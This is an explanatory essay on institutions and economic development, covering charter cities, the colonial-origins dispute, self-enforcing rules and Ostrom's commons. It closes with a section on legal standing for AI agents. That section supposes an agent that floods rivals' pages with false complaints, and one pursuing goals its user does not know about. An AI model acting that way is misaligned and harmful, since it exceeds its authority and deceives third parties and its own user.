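A state can solve Vanberg and Kerber's problem of where to put a new jurisdiction by letting part of its territory operate under different rules, which does not require secession. China did this in 1979, when it opened four special economic zones, three of them in Guangdong, next to Hong Kong. They had lower taxes and could approve foreign projects worth up to $30 million themselves. Beijing gave similar powers to fourteen coastal cities in 1984, and many inland cities then set up zones of their own. Vanberg and Kerber had this kind of trial and imitation in mind. However, the first zones had unusually good locations, so we cannot infer from their success how the same rules would have worked in a remote province.

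In 2009 the American economist Paul Romer proposed that poor countries set aside empty land for charter cities, which would adopt rules that had worked elsewhere and admit anyone who wanted to live under them. Honduras passed a law for largely self-governing zones in 2013, and investors founded one, Próspera, on the island of Roatán. A new government repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. In 2025 Próspera was still operating and pursuing a claim of nearly $11 billion against Honduras before an international tribunal. The zone lacked Weingast's third condition, since the state that had granted its powers could take them back. Investors may move their money into such a city because of its rules, but they cannot easily withdraw it once they have spent it on buildings.

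### Leaving or complaining

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to decline in a firm, organisation or state by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). The two can work together, because a government listens more carefully to people who might leave. But exit can also weaken voice. If a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education may be the first to move their children to a private one. The school then loses its most effective critics and, if its budget does not depend on the number of pupils, has less reason to improve. A dictator may likewise be glad to see his opponents emigrate.

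Exit therefore disciplines rule-makers only if they lose something they value when people leave. Those who leave must also want much the same things as those who stay, and anyone the rule harms must be able to leave or have a say in making it. The useless inspection met these conditions, but the abolition of the useful one did not, because the villagers had no vote in the towns and the town halls would have lost nothing if the villagers had left the valley.

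Even when the conditions hold, a government may grant private favours to keep those who can leave. If only one of East's ten workshops can move, the town hall can exempt it from the useless inspection and go on charging the other nine. Buchanan and Congleton's generality rule would prevent this by requiring East to inspect either every workshop or none. Inspecting everyone would bring East 27 from the nine that stay, while inspecting no one would bring it 20 from all ten, so it would keep the inspection and let the one workshop leave. If six workshops could move, inspecting everyone would bring only 12 from the four that stay, so East would abolish the inspection for all ten. Equal treatment thus lets people who cannot move benefit from the mobility of others, but only if enough others can move.

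## Do secure property and contract make societies richer?

Firms and families that can choose where to settle often pick places with honest courts and secure property, and those places tend to be rich. Buchanan, North and the Freiburg School all assumed that good rules are much of the reason. The correlation is well established. Johnson (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, compared incomes with ratings from Political Risk Services, a company that assesses countries for investors. He averaged its marks for low corruption, law and order, and the quality of officials on a scale from 0 to 6. Each extra point went with about twice the income per head.

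But we could see this pattern even if the rules did nothing to raise incomes. A rich country can pay its judges enough that they refuse bribes. Good schools, for example, might produce both honest courts and high incomes. And the experts who rate a country's institutions know whether it is rich, which may influence their ratings.

### Where settlers died

To measure the effect of rules alone, researchers would ideally assign them to countries by lottery. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, looked for a historical event that had worked a little like a lottery. Such an event, which economists call an instrument, must change a country's rules and affect its income only through them.

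Acemoglu and his co-authors chose the rate at which Europeans died in the colonies. In 1785 a British committee considered sending convicts to an island in the Gambia River, but decided that the death rate would be too high even for convicts, and the government sent them to Australia instead. The settlers there soon demanded jury trials and elected representatives, as in England. Where few Europeans could survive, colonial powers more often built states to extract wealth. In the Belgian Congo, taxes on Africans approached 60 per cent of their income in the 1920s and 1930s. Acemoglu and his co-authors argued that these differences outlasted independence because new rulers found it profitable to keep the institutions they inherited.

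Their sample was 64 former colonies. They measured institutions by a rating, from 0 to 10, of how safe investors were from expropriation between 1985 and 1995. The deaths were mostly those of soldiers, but they used deaths of bishops to fill gaps in the Latin American data.

Where settlers died 2.7 times as fast (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), the rating today is 0.61 points lower and the logarithm of income is 0.57 lower. If the deaths affect income only through institutions, dividing the income difference by the rating difference gives the effect of one rating point on the logarithm of income, which is 0.57/0.61, or about 0.93. The published estimate is 0.94.

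Nigeria scored 5.6 and Chile 7.8, a gap of 2.2 points. The last column of the table shows how many times richer a gap of that size makes a country, calculated as *e*^(2.2 × estimate). Chile was in fact about twelve and a half times as rich as Nigeria.

| Version | Estimate | Times richer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison, no instrument | 0.52 | 3.1 |
| Settler deaths as instrument | 0.94 | 7.9 |
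| Same, without the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 1.28 | 16.7 |
| Same, without Africa | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| Same, allowing for malaria today | 0.69 | 4.6 |

Every version implies a large effect, but the largest estimate is more than four times the smallest. Within Africa alone, the effect was not statistically significant.

The instrument nearly doubles the estimate, which is odd because if wealth improves institutions, the plain comparison should exaggerate their effect and a good instrument should reduce the estimate. DeLong (2026), in *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, gives two possible explanations. Either prosperity harms governance, or deaths in colonial times measure a country's institutions better than today's experts do. Acemoglu and colleagues preferred something like the second. Errors in a rating of institutions lead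 to an underestimate of their effect, and when they used a different rating to correct for such errors, they got 0.87. But if wealth affects both ratings, this correction doesn't remove the resulting bias. A third explanation is that colonial deaths are related to income through something other than institutions.

Malaria itself may keep countries poor today. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that malaria and yellow fever killed newcomers far more often than adults who had grown up with them. In Bengal and Madras, local troops in the British army died at annual rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000, while British troops there died at rates between 70 and 170. This is a good answer for adults, but malaria also kills many young children, and the estimate falls when one allows for malaria.

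### Nineteen bishops

In a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, the economist David Albouy (2012) went back to the sources for the death rates and found that 36 of the 64 countries had rates from outside their own borders. One French campaign region in western Mali supplied three different rates. Mali's rate was 2,940 deaths per 1,000 a year, based on a yellow fever epidemic that killed half of an expedition in two months. Niger's was 400, and the rate for five other countries, including Angola and Uganda, was 280.

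The death rates for sixteen Latin American countries rest on the deaths of 19 bishops. Bishops live more comfortably than soldiers, so Acemoglu and his co-authors multiplied the bishops' rates by 4.25 to match the rate for French soldiers fighting in Mexico. This made Mexico, Chile and Argentina look more than four times as deadly as the United States, whose rate came from soldiers in peacetime. Soldiers on campaign have worse food and water than soldiers in barracks and die of disease more often. Albouy showed that campaign rates were more common in the data for countries that are now poor and badly governed, which would by itself create part of the link between high death rates and poverty and bad government.

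Hong Kong fits the theory poorly. The mortality rate of 14.9 used for Hong Kong came from a force that had fought near Beijing. British soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at a rate of 285, yet Hong Kong became rich and property there became secure.

When Albouy kept only the 28 countries with death rates of their own, the link between deaths and institutions slipped only from 0.61 to 0.59, but it fell to 0.42 once he controlled for distance from the equator. When he instead controlled for rates from campaigns and from African labourers, the figure for the 28 countries was 0.35 with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could easily be zero. Because the method divides by this figure, the effect of institutions on income could be almost anything, and many of Albouy's confidence intervals are infinite.

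Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012), in a reply under the same title, objected that Albouy had dropped almost 60 per cent of the sample, although doctors and life insurers of the time had recorded plenty about those places. They also disputed his list of campaigns, many of which involved more marching than fighting. They added that his results depended heavily on Gambia, which had an extremely high death rate and a rather generous rating. They proposed capping all death rates at 250 per 1,000, which a leading army statistician of the time had considered the maximum for the unhealthiest places. With the cap, the estimate for all 64 countries is 0.82 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 1.19).

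Capping mortality rates is a sensible way to handle an epidemic death rate that has been multiplied by six. But it doesn't make up for missing records in some countries, and Albouy noted that it gives more weight to doubtful gaps such as the one between Argentina and the United States. Without the cap, Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate becomes very imprecise once they control for both continent and latitude, which they themselves called a cause for concern. Albouy has the better case about the data. The estimate of 0.94 is too fragile to rely on as a measure of the effect's size, although this doesn't show that the true effect is small.

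Economists have not settled the dispute. *Seeking Scientific Consensus* (Buchner, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 352 experts from spring 2024, a few months before Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize. Fifty-one per cent leaned towards Albouy and 38 per cent towards the original study. Agreement that institutions matter for development was nevertheless very high, so many economists evidently believe this for other reasons. Only about one in ten of those invited from citation lists took part.

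Johnson compared the original death rates with incomes from 2023 and found a link about as strong as with incomes from 1995. This shows that the gaps between former colonies have lasted. But the link could also have lasted if it ran through schools or climate rather than property rights.

*Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) dropped the assumption that each point on the rating has the same effect, and still found an almost straight line with nearly the original slope. It used the same death rates, so Albouy's objections also apply to it. *Testing the Validity of Instrumental Variable Sets in Causal Additive Models* (2026) tested whether settler deaths are a valid instrument by pairing them with a second candidate based on European population. The p-values were 0.21 and 0.25, which by the usual standards is no evidence against the pair. But both candidates reflect where Europeans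 settled. If settlers made countries rich by some means other than institutions, both would be invalid, and a test on 63 countries could easily miss it.

### What the settlers brought

Settlers also brought human capital, meaning their education and skills. In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) argued that human capital is a more basic source of growth than institutions. In their account, poor countries escape poverty through good policies, often under dictators, and improve their political institutions afterwards.

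Acemoglu and his co-authors had tried to account for the settlers' direct influence by controlling for the share of the population that was of European descent in 1975. The estimate stayed at 0.96. But a country may have inherited schools from settlers whose descendants are now few, so the check does not rule out an influence through education.

The two sides also mean different things by institutions. The expropriation rating records whether governments seize investments. A country can score well under a dictator who leaves factories alone because he wants the tax revenue, although nothing stops him from changing his mind. Glaeser and his colleagues call this a policy choice. In Buchanan's terms, it is a move in the game, and becomes a rule only when it binds the dictator too. Because the rating does not separate chosen policies from binding rules, even a perfect instrument for it would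 show only that secure property makes countries richer, not that restraining rulers does.

### Rulers and contracts

North, in his earlier work, and Greif focused mainly on transaction costs and asked how traders could rely on each other's promises, whereas *Violence and Social Orders* focused mainly on power. Acemoglu and Johnson (2005), in *Unbundling Institutions*, tried to find out which matters more. They distinguished property rights institutions, which protect people from governments and powerful elites, from contracting institutions, which let private parties enforce their agreements.

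Settler deaths and population density before colonisation serve as instruments for property rights institutions. The identity of the colonial power serves as the instrument for contracting institutions, since colonisers left different legal systems behind. With these instruments, property rights institutions had large effects on long-run growth, investment and financial development, whereas contracting institutions seemed to affect only the form that finance takes.

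Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that people can often work around bad courts but find it harder to work around a predatory ruler. Suppose a mill costs 100 to build and would earn 130. If the courts are useless, the miller can protect himself by selling only for cash or to people he knows. That might cut his earnings to 115, but he would still build. If the ruler seizes one mill in three, the miller can't protect himself by choosing whom he deals with. He would earn 87 on average, so he would not build.

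The result favours those who put power first, but only moderately. The property finding rests partly on the disputed death rates. The contract finding compares countries that all have some courts and some customs of fair dealing, so it measures the effect of better or worse formal enforcement, not what would happen if nobody could rely on any promise. The finding that merchants manage with poor courts fits Greif's work on the Maghribis, who traded across the Mediterranean largely on reputation. It is harder to reconcile with his explanation of Europe's later growth, which gives courts and written contracts an important role.

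### Two Koreas

In *Institutions as the Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson treat the division of Korea as close to a natural experiment. The two halves shared a language and a long history, and had roughly similar incomes in 1945, when Japanese rule ended. The North then adopted central planning and state ownership, while the South kept private property and markets.

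Johnson reports that South Korean income per head rose from less than 10 per cent of the American level in 1960 to more than 70 per cent today. South Korean income is now about 45 times what it was in 1946, while the North's has not risen for decades. Figures for North Korea are unreliable, but night-time satellite photographs show the South brightly lit and the North mostly dark.

This comparison controls for culture and geography far better than a study of 64 former colonies can. But the two states also diverged in other ways, including their allies, foreign trade and military burdens, and one pair of countries cannot show how much each difference contributed.

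Korea also fits the argument of Glaeser and colleagues, who credit postwar East Asia's success to dictators who favoured growth. The South grew fast under military rule from the 1960s and became a stable democracy only from the late 1980s. For the first decades, the comparison is therefore between two dictatorships, of which the South mostly let people own and run businesses. This is strong evidence that private property and markets do better than central planning, but little evidence on whether a country needs to restrain its rulers before it can grow.

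### Titles and tribunals

Comparisons inside one country hold its government constant. In 1981 landless families occupied privately owned wasteland in a poor suburb of Buenos Aires, believing that it belonged to the state. In 1984 a law expropriated the land to give it to the squatters and offered the owners compensation. Some owners accepted, and the families on their plots received titles. Others sued for more money, which left the families on their plots waiting for years. The squatters could not have known in 1981 which owners would sue, so who got a title was largely a matter of chance.

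Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky compared the two groups in *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010). Families with titles had better houses and smaller households, and their children got more schooling. They had only slightly more access to credit and did not earn more from work. The credit result counts against the popular idea that titles help the poor mainly by giving them something to borrow against. Titles led families to invest in their homes and children, and any gain in income would have to come later.

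This design isolates the effect of a title much better than a comparison of countries does. But it applies only where the state respects the titles it issues. The squatters gained their security because the state took land from someone else. If that made other landowners more afraid of expropriation, the harm would not appear in a comparison between neighbouring squatters.

India provides a similar test for contracts. A 1993 law set up special tribunals to help banks recover large debts faster than in the ordinary courts. The tribunals opened at different times in different states and heard only claims above a fixed sum. Sujata Visaria, in *Legal Reform and Loan Repayment* (2009), could therefore compare large loans with small ones before and after a tribunal opened. Borrowers with large loans began to repay more punctually, and the bank she studied charged between 1.4 and 2 percentage points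 less interest on new large loans.

Ulf von Lilienfeld-Toal, Dilip Mookherjee and Visaria found in *The Distributive Impact of Reforms in Credit Enforcement* (2012) that after the tribunals opened and enforcement became faster, large firms borrowed more and small firms borrowed less. They argue that wealthy borrowers could now pledge more of their assets, and so took a larger share of a limited supply of credit. A study of the whole economy might find little effect on growth even though the reform changed who could invest. This may partly explain why Acemoglu and Johnson found that contracting institutions affect the form of finance but not growth.

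### Separating rules from circumstances

A government could separate the effects of property titles or faster courts from those of local conditions by introducing these reforms first in randomly chosen districts. Researchers would have to follow incomes for decades and count losses to people outside the scheme as well as gains to those inside it. Nobody can randomly assign restraints on rulers, so the best evidence on their effects comes from places where outsiders imposed new rules for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

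Napoleonic Germany is one such case. French armies abolished serfdom and guild privileges in the territories they controlled and introduced a civil code. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson found that towns grew faster in the reformed territories in the second half of the nineteenth century. The French chose territories for military reasons, which makes it more likely that the reforms caused the growth. But they held the Rhineland longest, and its closeness to the coalfields that German industry would soon need may explain some of that growth. The reforms also opened trades to newcomers as well as protecting owners, and the study doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

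The order of events could help show whether education or rules make countries richer. If Glaeser and his co-authors are right, schooling and income should usually rise before rulers accept restraints, and restraints that arrive early should do little for growth. If Acemoglu and his co-authors are right, countries that adopt restraints should then grow faster than countries with similar schooling that do not. The test would need reforms whose timing did not depend on expected growth, because a ruler may accept restraints when he already expects the country to become rich soon.

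## Can rules hold without an outside enforcer?

Comparisons of rich and poor countries record whether a country has honest courts and restrained rulers, but they don't explain why judges and soldiers do their duty. When Ann and Ben adopted a fine of 2 for raiding, they assumed that an official would catch raiders and collect the money. But the official may take bribes. A supervisor could punish him for that, but then somebody has to watch the supervisor. Hamlin points out that this creates a regress, because the rules about enforcement need enforcing too.

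The most serious objection to the distinction between choosing rules and playing by them is that a society has no outside enforcer. A casino can enforce the rules of poker because it isn't playing. But everyone in a society is a player, including the judge, so a rule constrains people only if someone has an incentive to enforce it.

Hamlin thinks order is possible because many people keep rules without calculating whether they would gain by breaking them. If hardly anyone did, a society would badly need enforcement but could not organise it, since the police would break the rules as well. He is probably right, but he does not explain how the habit survives where people gain by cheating. Game theorists have tried to explain how rules could hold even among people who care only about themselves.

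### Rules as equilibria

North studied the content of rules and treated enforcement as a cost. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions: Rules or Equilibria?*, compare this with a newer approach that treats an institution as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody wants to abandon while others keep to it. Americans drive on the right because they expect other drivers to do so, and they would continue without police. A law requiring men to drive on the right and women on the left would fail, however clear its wording.

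A written rule can differ from how people behave. Greif and Kingston give the example of Massachusetts highways, where the speed limit is 65 miles per hour. Police there never stop a car at 68 but sometimes stop one at 85, and drivers adjust to what they expect the police to do. Calling this an informal limit of 75 names the behaviour without explaining it.

The political scientist Randall Calvert concluded that "institution" is just a name for certain parts of certain equilibria. The economist Kaushik Basu applied the idea to law. A new statute does not physically enable police or citizens to do anything they could not do before. It changes behaviour only if it changes what people expect of one another and of the police. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) summarises Basu's theory as the view that law gives officials a focal point, an outcome that each person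 chooses because she expects the others to choose it.

Rules matter even when behavior is self-enforcing, because many situations have several equilibria and people need some way to settle on one. In September 1967 Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single morning. Driving on either side was self-enforcing, but no driver could have made the change alone, and the law set a time for everyone to switch. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, similarly explains the foundations of political institutions as the selection of one equilibrium in a more fundamental game. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, distinguishes defining institutions from explaining them. One can therefore call them rules and still use equilibria to explain why people follow them.

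The distinction between rules and play still holds, but constitutional choice is narrower than Buchanan supposed, because people can choose only among rules that they would later have reason to keep. Unanimous agreement on a rule does not guarantee that they will have such a reason. Buchanan expected the winners from a reform to compensate the losers. Greif and Kingston, following Acemoglu, reply that a group that gives up its power cannot make the others compensate it later, while a group that keeps its power cannot convincingly promise not to use it. A reform that would benefit everyone may then fail because neither side can trust the other's promise.

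The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Why a Constitution?* (1989) that a constitution coordinates people and is not a contract. Parties to a contract are each tempted to take the benefit without doing their part, so they need a court. A constitution creates the courts, so it cannot depend on them in the same way. Hardin thought it lasts because, once most people act under it, a faction that wants a different one has to persuade a great many others to switch at the same time. His argument explains why people accept a constitution they would never have chosen, and why unfair constitutions can last, which means that a constitution's stability is no evidence that people consented to it.

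### Resisting a ruler together

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applied this reasoning to the state's commitment problem. A ruler respects limits only if he would lose by breaking them, and he would lose only if enough of his subjects resisted together.

Cason and Mui (2012) assign payoffs to the model in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. A ruler can take 6 from Ann, from Ben or from both. Half of what he takes is wasted, so he gains 3 from each victim. A seizure fails only if Ann and Ben both resist, and anyone who resists loses 1 whether or not the seizure fails.

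If the ruler robs both Ann and Ben, they do best to resist together, since each then loses 1 instead of 6. But someone who resists alone loses 7, so each has to trust the other to resist too. A cleverer ruler robs only Ann and gives Ben 1 of the proceeds. The table shows what each then gains or loses, with Ann's result first.

| | Ben resists | Ben gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann resists** | −1, −1 | −7, +1 |
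| **Ann gives in** | −6, 0 | −6, +1 |

Ben does better by giving in whatever Ann does. Ann can see this, so she gives in too, and the ruler keeps 2.

The result can change if the three expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose everyone expects that once either subject fails to resist a seizure, neither will ever resist again, and the ruler will rob both every year. If Ben gives in, he gains 1 this year instead of losing 1, so he is 2 better off, but he loses 6 in every later year. Suppose he values next year's income at δ times this year's. He will then resist as long as 6δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which is true when δ is at least one quarter. A ruler who expects both to resist takes nothing.

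This works only if Ann and Ben agree on what counts as a breach. If Ann thinks a ruler may never take land without a trial, and Ben thinks wartime is an exception, the ruler can safely take Ann's land during a war. Weingast used the Glorious Revolution as his example. James II had relied on the Tories against the Whigs, but when he attacked the Tories' interests too, the two parties joined to remove him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed acts that both would treat as breaches. Murrell called the resulting Bill of Rights insignificant, but on Weingast's account even a list of old rights was useful because it showed each party what the other would resist.

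Cason and Mui tested the model on 378 people and compared the results with an earlier experiment on 144 others. Most rulers soon learned to rob one subject and bribe the other. The table shows how often they did so in the later rounds.

| | No messages between subjects | Messages between subjects |
|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same partners for 50 rounds | 67.4% | Under 45% |

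In another version, each group had a seven-in-eight chance of meeting for another round. The theory requires only a one-in-four chance for an equilibrium with an honest ruler to exist, but most groups did not reach one. Without messages, rulers still seized something 87.9 per cent of the time.

One reason is that the ruler can also punish a subject who helps the other to resist. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the ruler seized something in at least six rounds. In 13 of these games both subjects resisted a divisive seizure in the first round, and in 10 of the 13 the ruler next robbed the subject he had favoured. When the experimenters prevented the ruler from telling which subject was which from one round to the next, joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent.

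Subjects could send each other only one non-binding signal, to resist or to give in. They resisted together in 48 to 70 per cent of cases when both had signalled resistance, depending on the version, but almost never when the favoured subject had not. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, found that joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when subjects could write freely instead of sending restricted messages. These subjects risked a few dollars, whereas people who defy a real ruler may go to prison, so the experiments probably overstate how readily people resist. But the results help to explain why autocrats try so hard to control what their subjects say to each other.

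Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, think the American constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery, over which the country later fought a civil war.

### Law without police

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) ask whether law could work without a central enforcer. The law merchant model assumed that everyone recognises cheating when they see it. Hadfield and Weingast drop this assumption. One buyer may think that late delivery breaks the contract, while another cares only about quality.

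In the model, two buyers deal with one seller every season. Suppose each buyer pays 10 in advance for goods that cost the seller 6 to supply, and the seller values next season's profit at 90% of the same profit today. Cheating one buyer saves him 6. If only that buyer stays away next season, he loses a profit of 4, worth 3.6 today, so he gains by cheating. If both stay away, he loses profit worth 7.2 today, which is more than he saves, so he deals honestly. Each buyer therefore needs the other's help to deter cheating.

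Two buyers can coordinate a boycott of a seller who cheats by adopting a common classification of wrongs, such as the rulings of a guild or of village elders. Suppose the goods are worth 15 to a buyer, and without any deterrent the seller cheats him one time in five. His average profit is then 2 a season, compared with 5 if the seller were honest. If the other buyer has begun a boycott, joining it for a season means giving up that profit of 2. Provided he values next season's profit at 0.9 of this season's, joining pays if the common rules will prevent at least 7 per cent of the wrongs he cares about.

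Starting a boycott is harder. The buyer who goes first gives up two seasons' trade without knowing whether the other buyer will follow. If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that, the rules must prevent at least 31 per cent of the wrongs that matter to him for starting to be worthwhile. A community may therefore fail to create a legal order that its members would gladly have joined.

Once the boycott works, each buyer has a private reason to punish wrongs done to the other. If one buyer fails to take part, the other will infer that the common rules no longer suit him and will stop helping him. The rules have to be public, so that both buyers classify a case in the same way, and stable, so that helping today brings protection later. They also have to cover both buyers' interests. Hayek and others had valued these qualities as limits on a coercive state, but here they help sustain a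 legal order without a state.

Without a central enforcer, however, the rules need to protect only the people whose help is necessary for punishment, so they can be general among those people and still exclude everyone else. Hadfield and Weingast observe that if two members of an elite can deter the seller alone, the rules may ignore wrongs done to a peasant. They also acknowledge that they cannot yet explain how to build a legal order where none exists.

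### Pastures, cattle and clans

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a pasture, fishery or irrigation system. Each user gains by taking more, but all suffer if everyone does, so many economists had thought that only private ownership or government control could prevent ruin. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described villages that had avoided it for centuries. In Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half the money, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule.

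By comparing commons that lasted with others that failed, Ostrom derived eight design principles:

1. Clear boundaries show who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who gain more also contribute more.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who monitor are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeated or serious offences.
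6. Users can settle disputes cheaply and nearby.
7. Governments let the users make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups arranged in layers.

Several of these principles make enforcement easy or worthwhile for the people who do it. For example, a low fine for a first offence keeps a user who made a mistake from turning against the whole arrangement. But Ostrom derived the principles from cases whose outcomes she already knew. The seventh also depends on a government that does not interfere. Greif and Kingston report that she found success more likely in groups with few decision-makers, similar interests and long time horizons.

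The ranchers Robert Ellickson studied in Shasta County also met these conditions. Neighbours kept a rough mental account of favours and damage. If someone let his cattle stray too often, the others gossiped about him, and if that failed they might threaten his animals. Ellickson expected groups to develop efficient customs where gossip travels easily and power is widely spread. But the county had sheriffs and courts, which limited how far any quarrel could go. The ranchers turned to the law more readily in disputes with outsiders, such as motorists who had hit a cow.

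Trading communities can outgrow this kind of order. As eBay grew in the late 1990s, ratings by buyers and sellers were no longer enough to keep traders honest, and the company gradually added formal rules against cheating and ways to settle disputes. eBay acted as an outside enforcer, since it could exclude users.

Somalia is a harder test because its central government collapsed in 1991. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared the last years of the old regime with 2000–2005 and found improvement on 14 of 18 measures of development. Life expectancy rose from 46 to about 48 years, but adult literacy fell. Somalis relied largely on customary law, under which elders judged disputes. A wrongdoer's relatives had to help pay compensation, which gave them a reason to restrain him.

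Leeson's comparison shows that a predatory state can be worse than none, but not that statelessness is safe. It leaves out the civil war and famine of the early 1990s, which killed hundreds of thousands of people, and some of the later gains may have come from foreign aid or money sent home by emigrants. Customary law best protected people whose clans were strong enough to demand compensation. Members of weaker minorities often lost their land to armed groups, much as Hadfield and Weingast's peasant would.

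### Agreements and punishments in the laboratory

Field studies cannot separate the effect of talking from that of punishment, since real communities usually have both. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner 1992) separated them in an experiment. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment that paid 5 per token and a common pool that paid 23 − *X*/4 per token, where *X* was the total number of tokens in the pool. The group's gain over the safe investment is *X*(18 − *X*/4), which peaks at 324 when *X* is 36. But selfish players would put in 64 tokens between them and reduce the gain to 128, about 40 per cent of the maximum. Some groups could talk, and in some each player could pay a fee to fine another. The table gives the results for groups whose members had 25 tokens each.

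| | Share of maximum gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | 73% |
| Fines, no talking | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

People who could fine each other but not talk ended up worse off than people who could do neither. They had no agreed standard, so they spent heavily on punishment without restraining each other much. Groups that had made an agreement and chosen fines to support it rarely needed to use them. Groups that rejected fines did much worse, so some of this success may reflect the kind of group that chooses fines.

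Later work gives clearer support for talking than for fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports that punishment by other users did not raise cooperation or the yield from a shared resource, whether or not people could make agreements. Punishment had worked better in simpler games, where each contribution always brought the same return.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach used such a game in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), and let people choose their own rules. In each of 30 rounds, 84 students chose between a group with punishment and one without it. They then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to a project, which multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. In the group with punishment, a member could spend one token to take three from another member,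 or to give another member one as a reward.

Only about a third of the students chose the group with punishment at first, but more than 90 per cent belonged to it by the end. Its members contributed nearly everything, while contributions in the other group fell to almost nothing. Many students who had contributed little before moving contributed a lot immediately afterwards. So students moved to the group with better rules, as Vanberg and Kerber hoped people would among jurisdictions. But students could move freely and see what everyone had contributed, which made it easy to compare the groups and to punish.

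The experimenters' computer was also an outside enforcer, since it carried out each punishment and the victim could not refuse it. When Nikos Nikiforakis let victims strike back at those who had punished them, in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), people punished less and cooperation collapsed. Laboratory punishment thus works best when somebody has already solved the problem of violence, which North, Wallis and Weingast thought had to come first.

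In *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles* (2008), Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson let people produce goods and steal from one another. Theft reduced their earnings but did not stop them from producing. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange in Long-Distance Trade* (2008), Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Wilson placed people in three villages that could obtain one good only from abroad. Some groups had a history of enforced property rights and others did not. Groups without that history were worse at forming the personal ties that specialisation required, and so at trading over long distances. In this experiment, at least, early enforcement helped people develop the trust that later exchange depended on.

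### When the enforcers are players too

A rule can hold without an outside enforcer if people can see breaches and agree on what counts as one, and if those who must punish expect to gain more from preserving the rule than they lose by punishing. The offender must also be unable to leave easily or retaliate with much force. Agreement on what counts as a breach deserves more attention than it usually gets. Fines achieved little without such agreement in Ostrom's laboratory, and rulers in Cason and Mui's game did worst when their subjects could tell each other what they would do.

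Large societies of strangers seldom meet these conditions, so they need courts and police. A state still faces the regress, but on a smaller scale. A few thousand judges and officers, who know each other and expect long careers, can watch one another much more easily than millions of citizens can. Citizens then need to agree only on when the officials have gone too far.

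## What legal standing would AI agents need?

Courts and police can hold a stranger to the rules only if they can find her and take away something she wants to keep. A contract with her is worth signing because she will still exist when the goods are due, and because a court can seize her savings if she fails to deliver. Property also needs an owner who continues to exist, and liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, needs someone with money. An AI agent may meet none of these conditions. Its user can start it to make one purchase and delete it a minute later. It may own nothing, and a fine will not deter it if losing money would not hinder its goals.

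Human beings did not always have a legal identity either. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that governments had to create it. The Qin rulers in China imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BC so that they could tax and conscript people, and in ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or go to court. AI agents had no comparable system when Hadfield and Koh wrote, and the paper described two ways to build one.

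### A human who answers for the agent

One way is to require every agent that makes a contract to have a registered person or company behind it who is legally liable for whatever the agent does. But courts seldom make people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. An employer, for example, is liable for what an employee does within the authority the employer gave or seemed to give. Suppose a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make a million by selling goods online, and the agent floods its rivals' pages with false complaints. The instruction is so broad that it is hard to say where the agent's authority ended.

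Legislators could make the user pay for any harm her agent causes. She would then have a reason to choose a safer agent, or to use agents less, even if she cannot supervise each step, and the victim would get some money. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are therefore only partly right to object, in *How to Count AIs*, that such liability deters nothing where no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. But the user may be bankrupt or live abroad, and her agent may be pursuing a goal that she knows nothing about. Arbel and colleagues compare her to a shop whose employee goes on a murderous rampage. The law may hold the shop liable if it chose or supervised him badly, but it also needs to be able to punish the employee.

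### An agent that answers for itself

The alternative is legal personhood, the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies already have it, although they are not people. Hadfield and Koh note that an agent with this status would need assets in its own name and under its control, which a court could seize to pay damages. Without such assets, someone who won a lawsuit against the agent could be unable to collect any damages.

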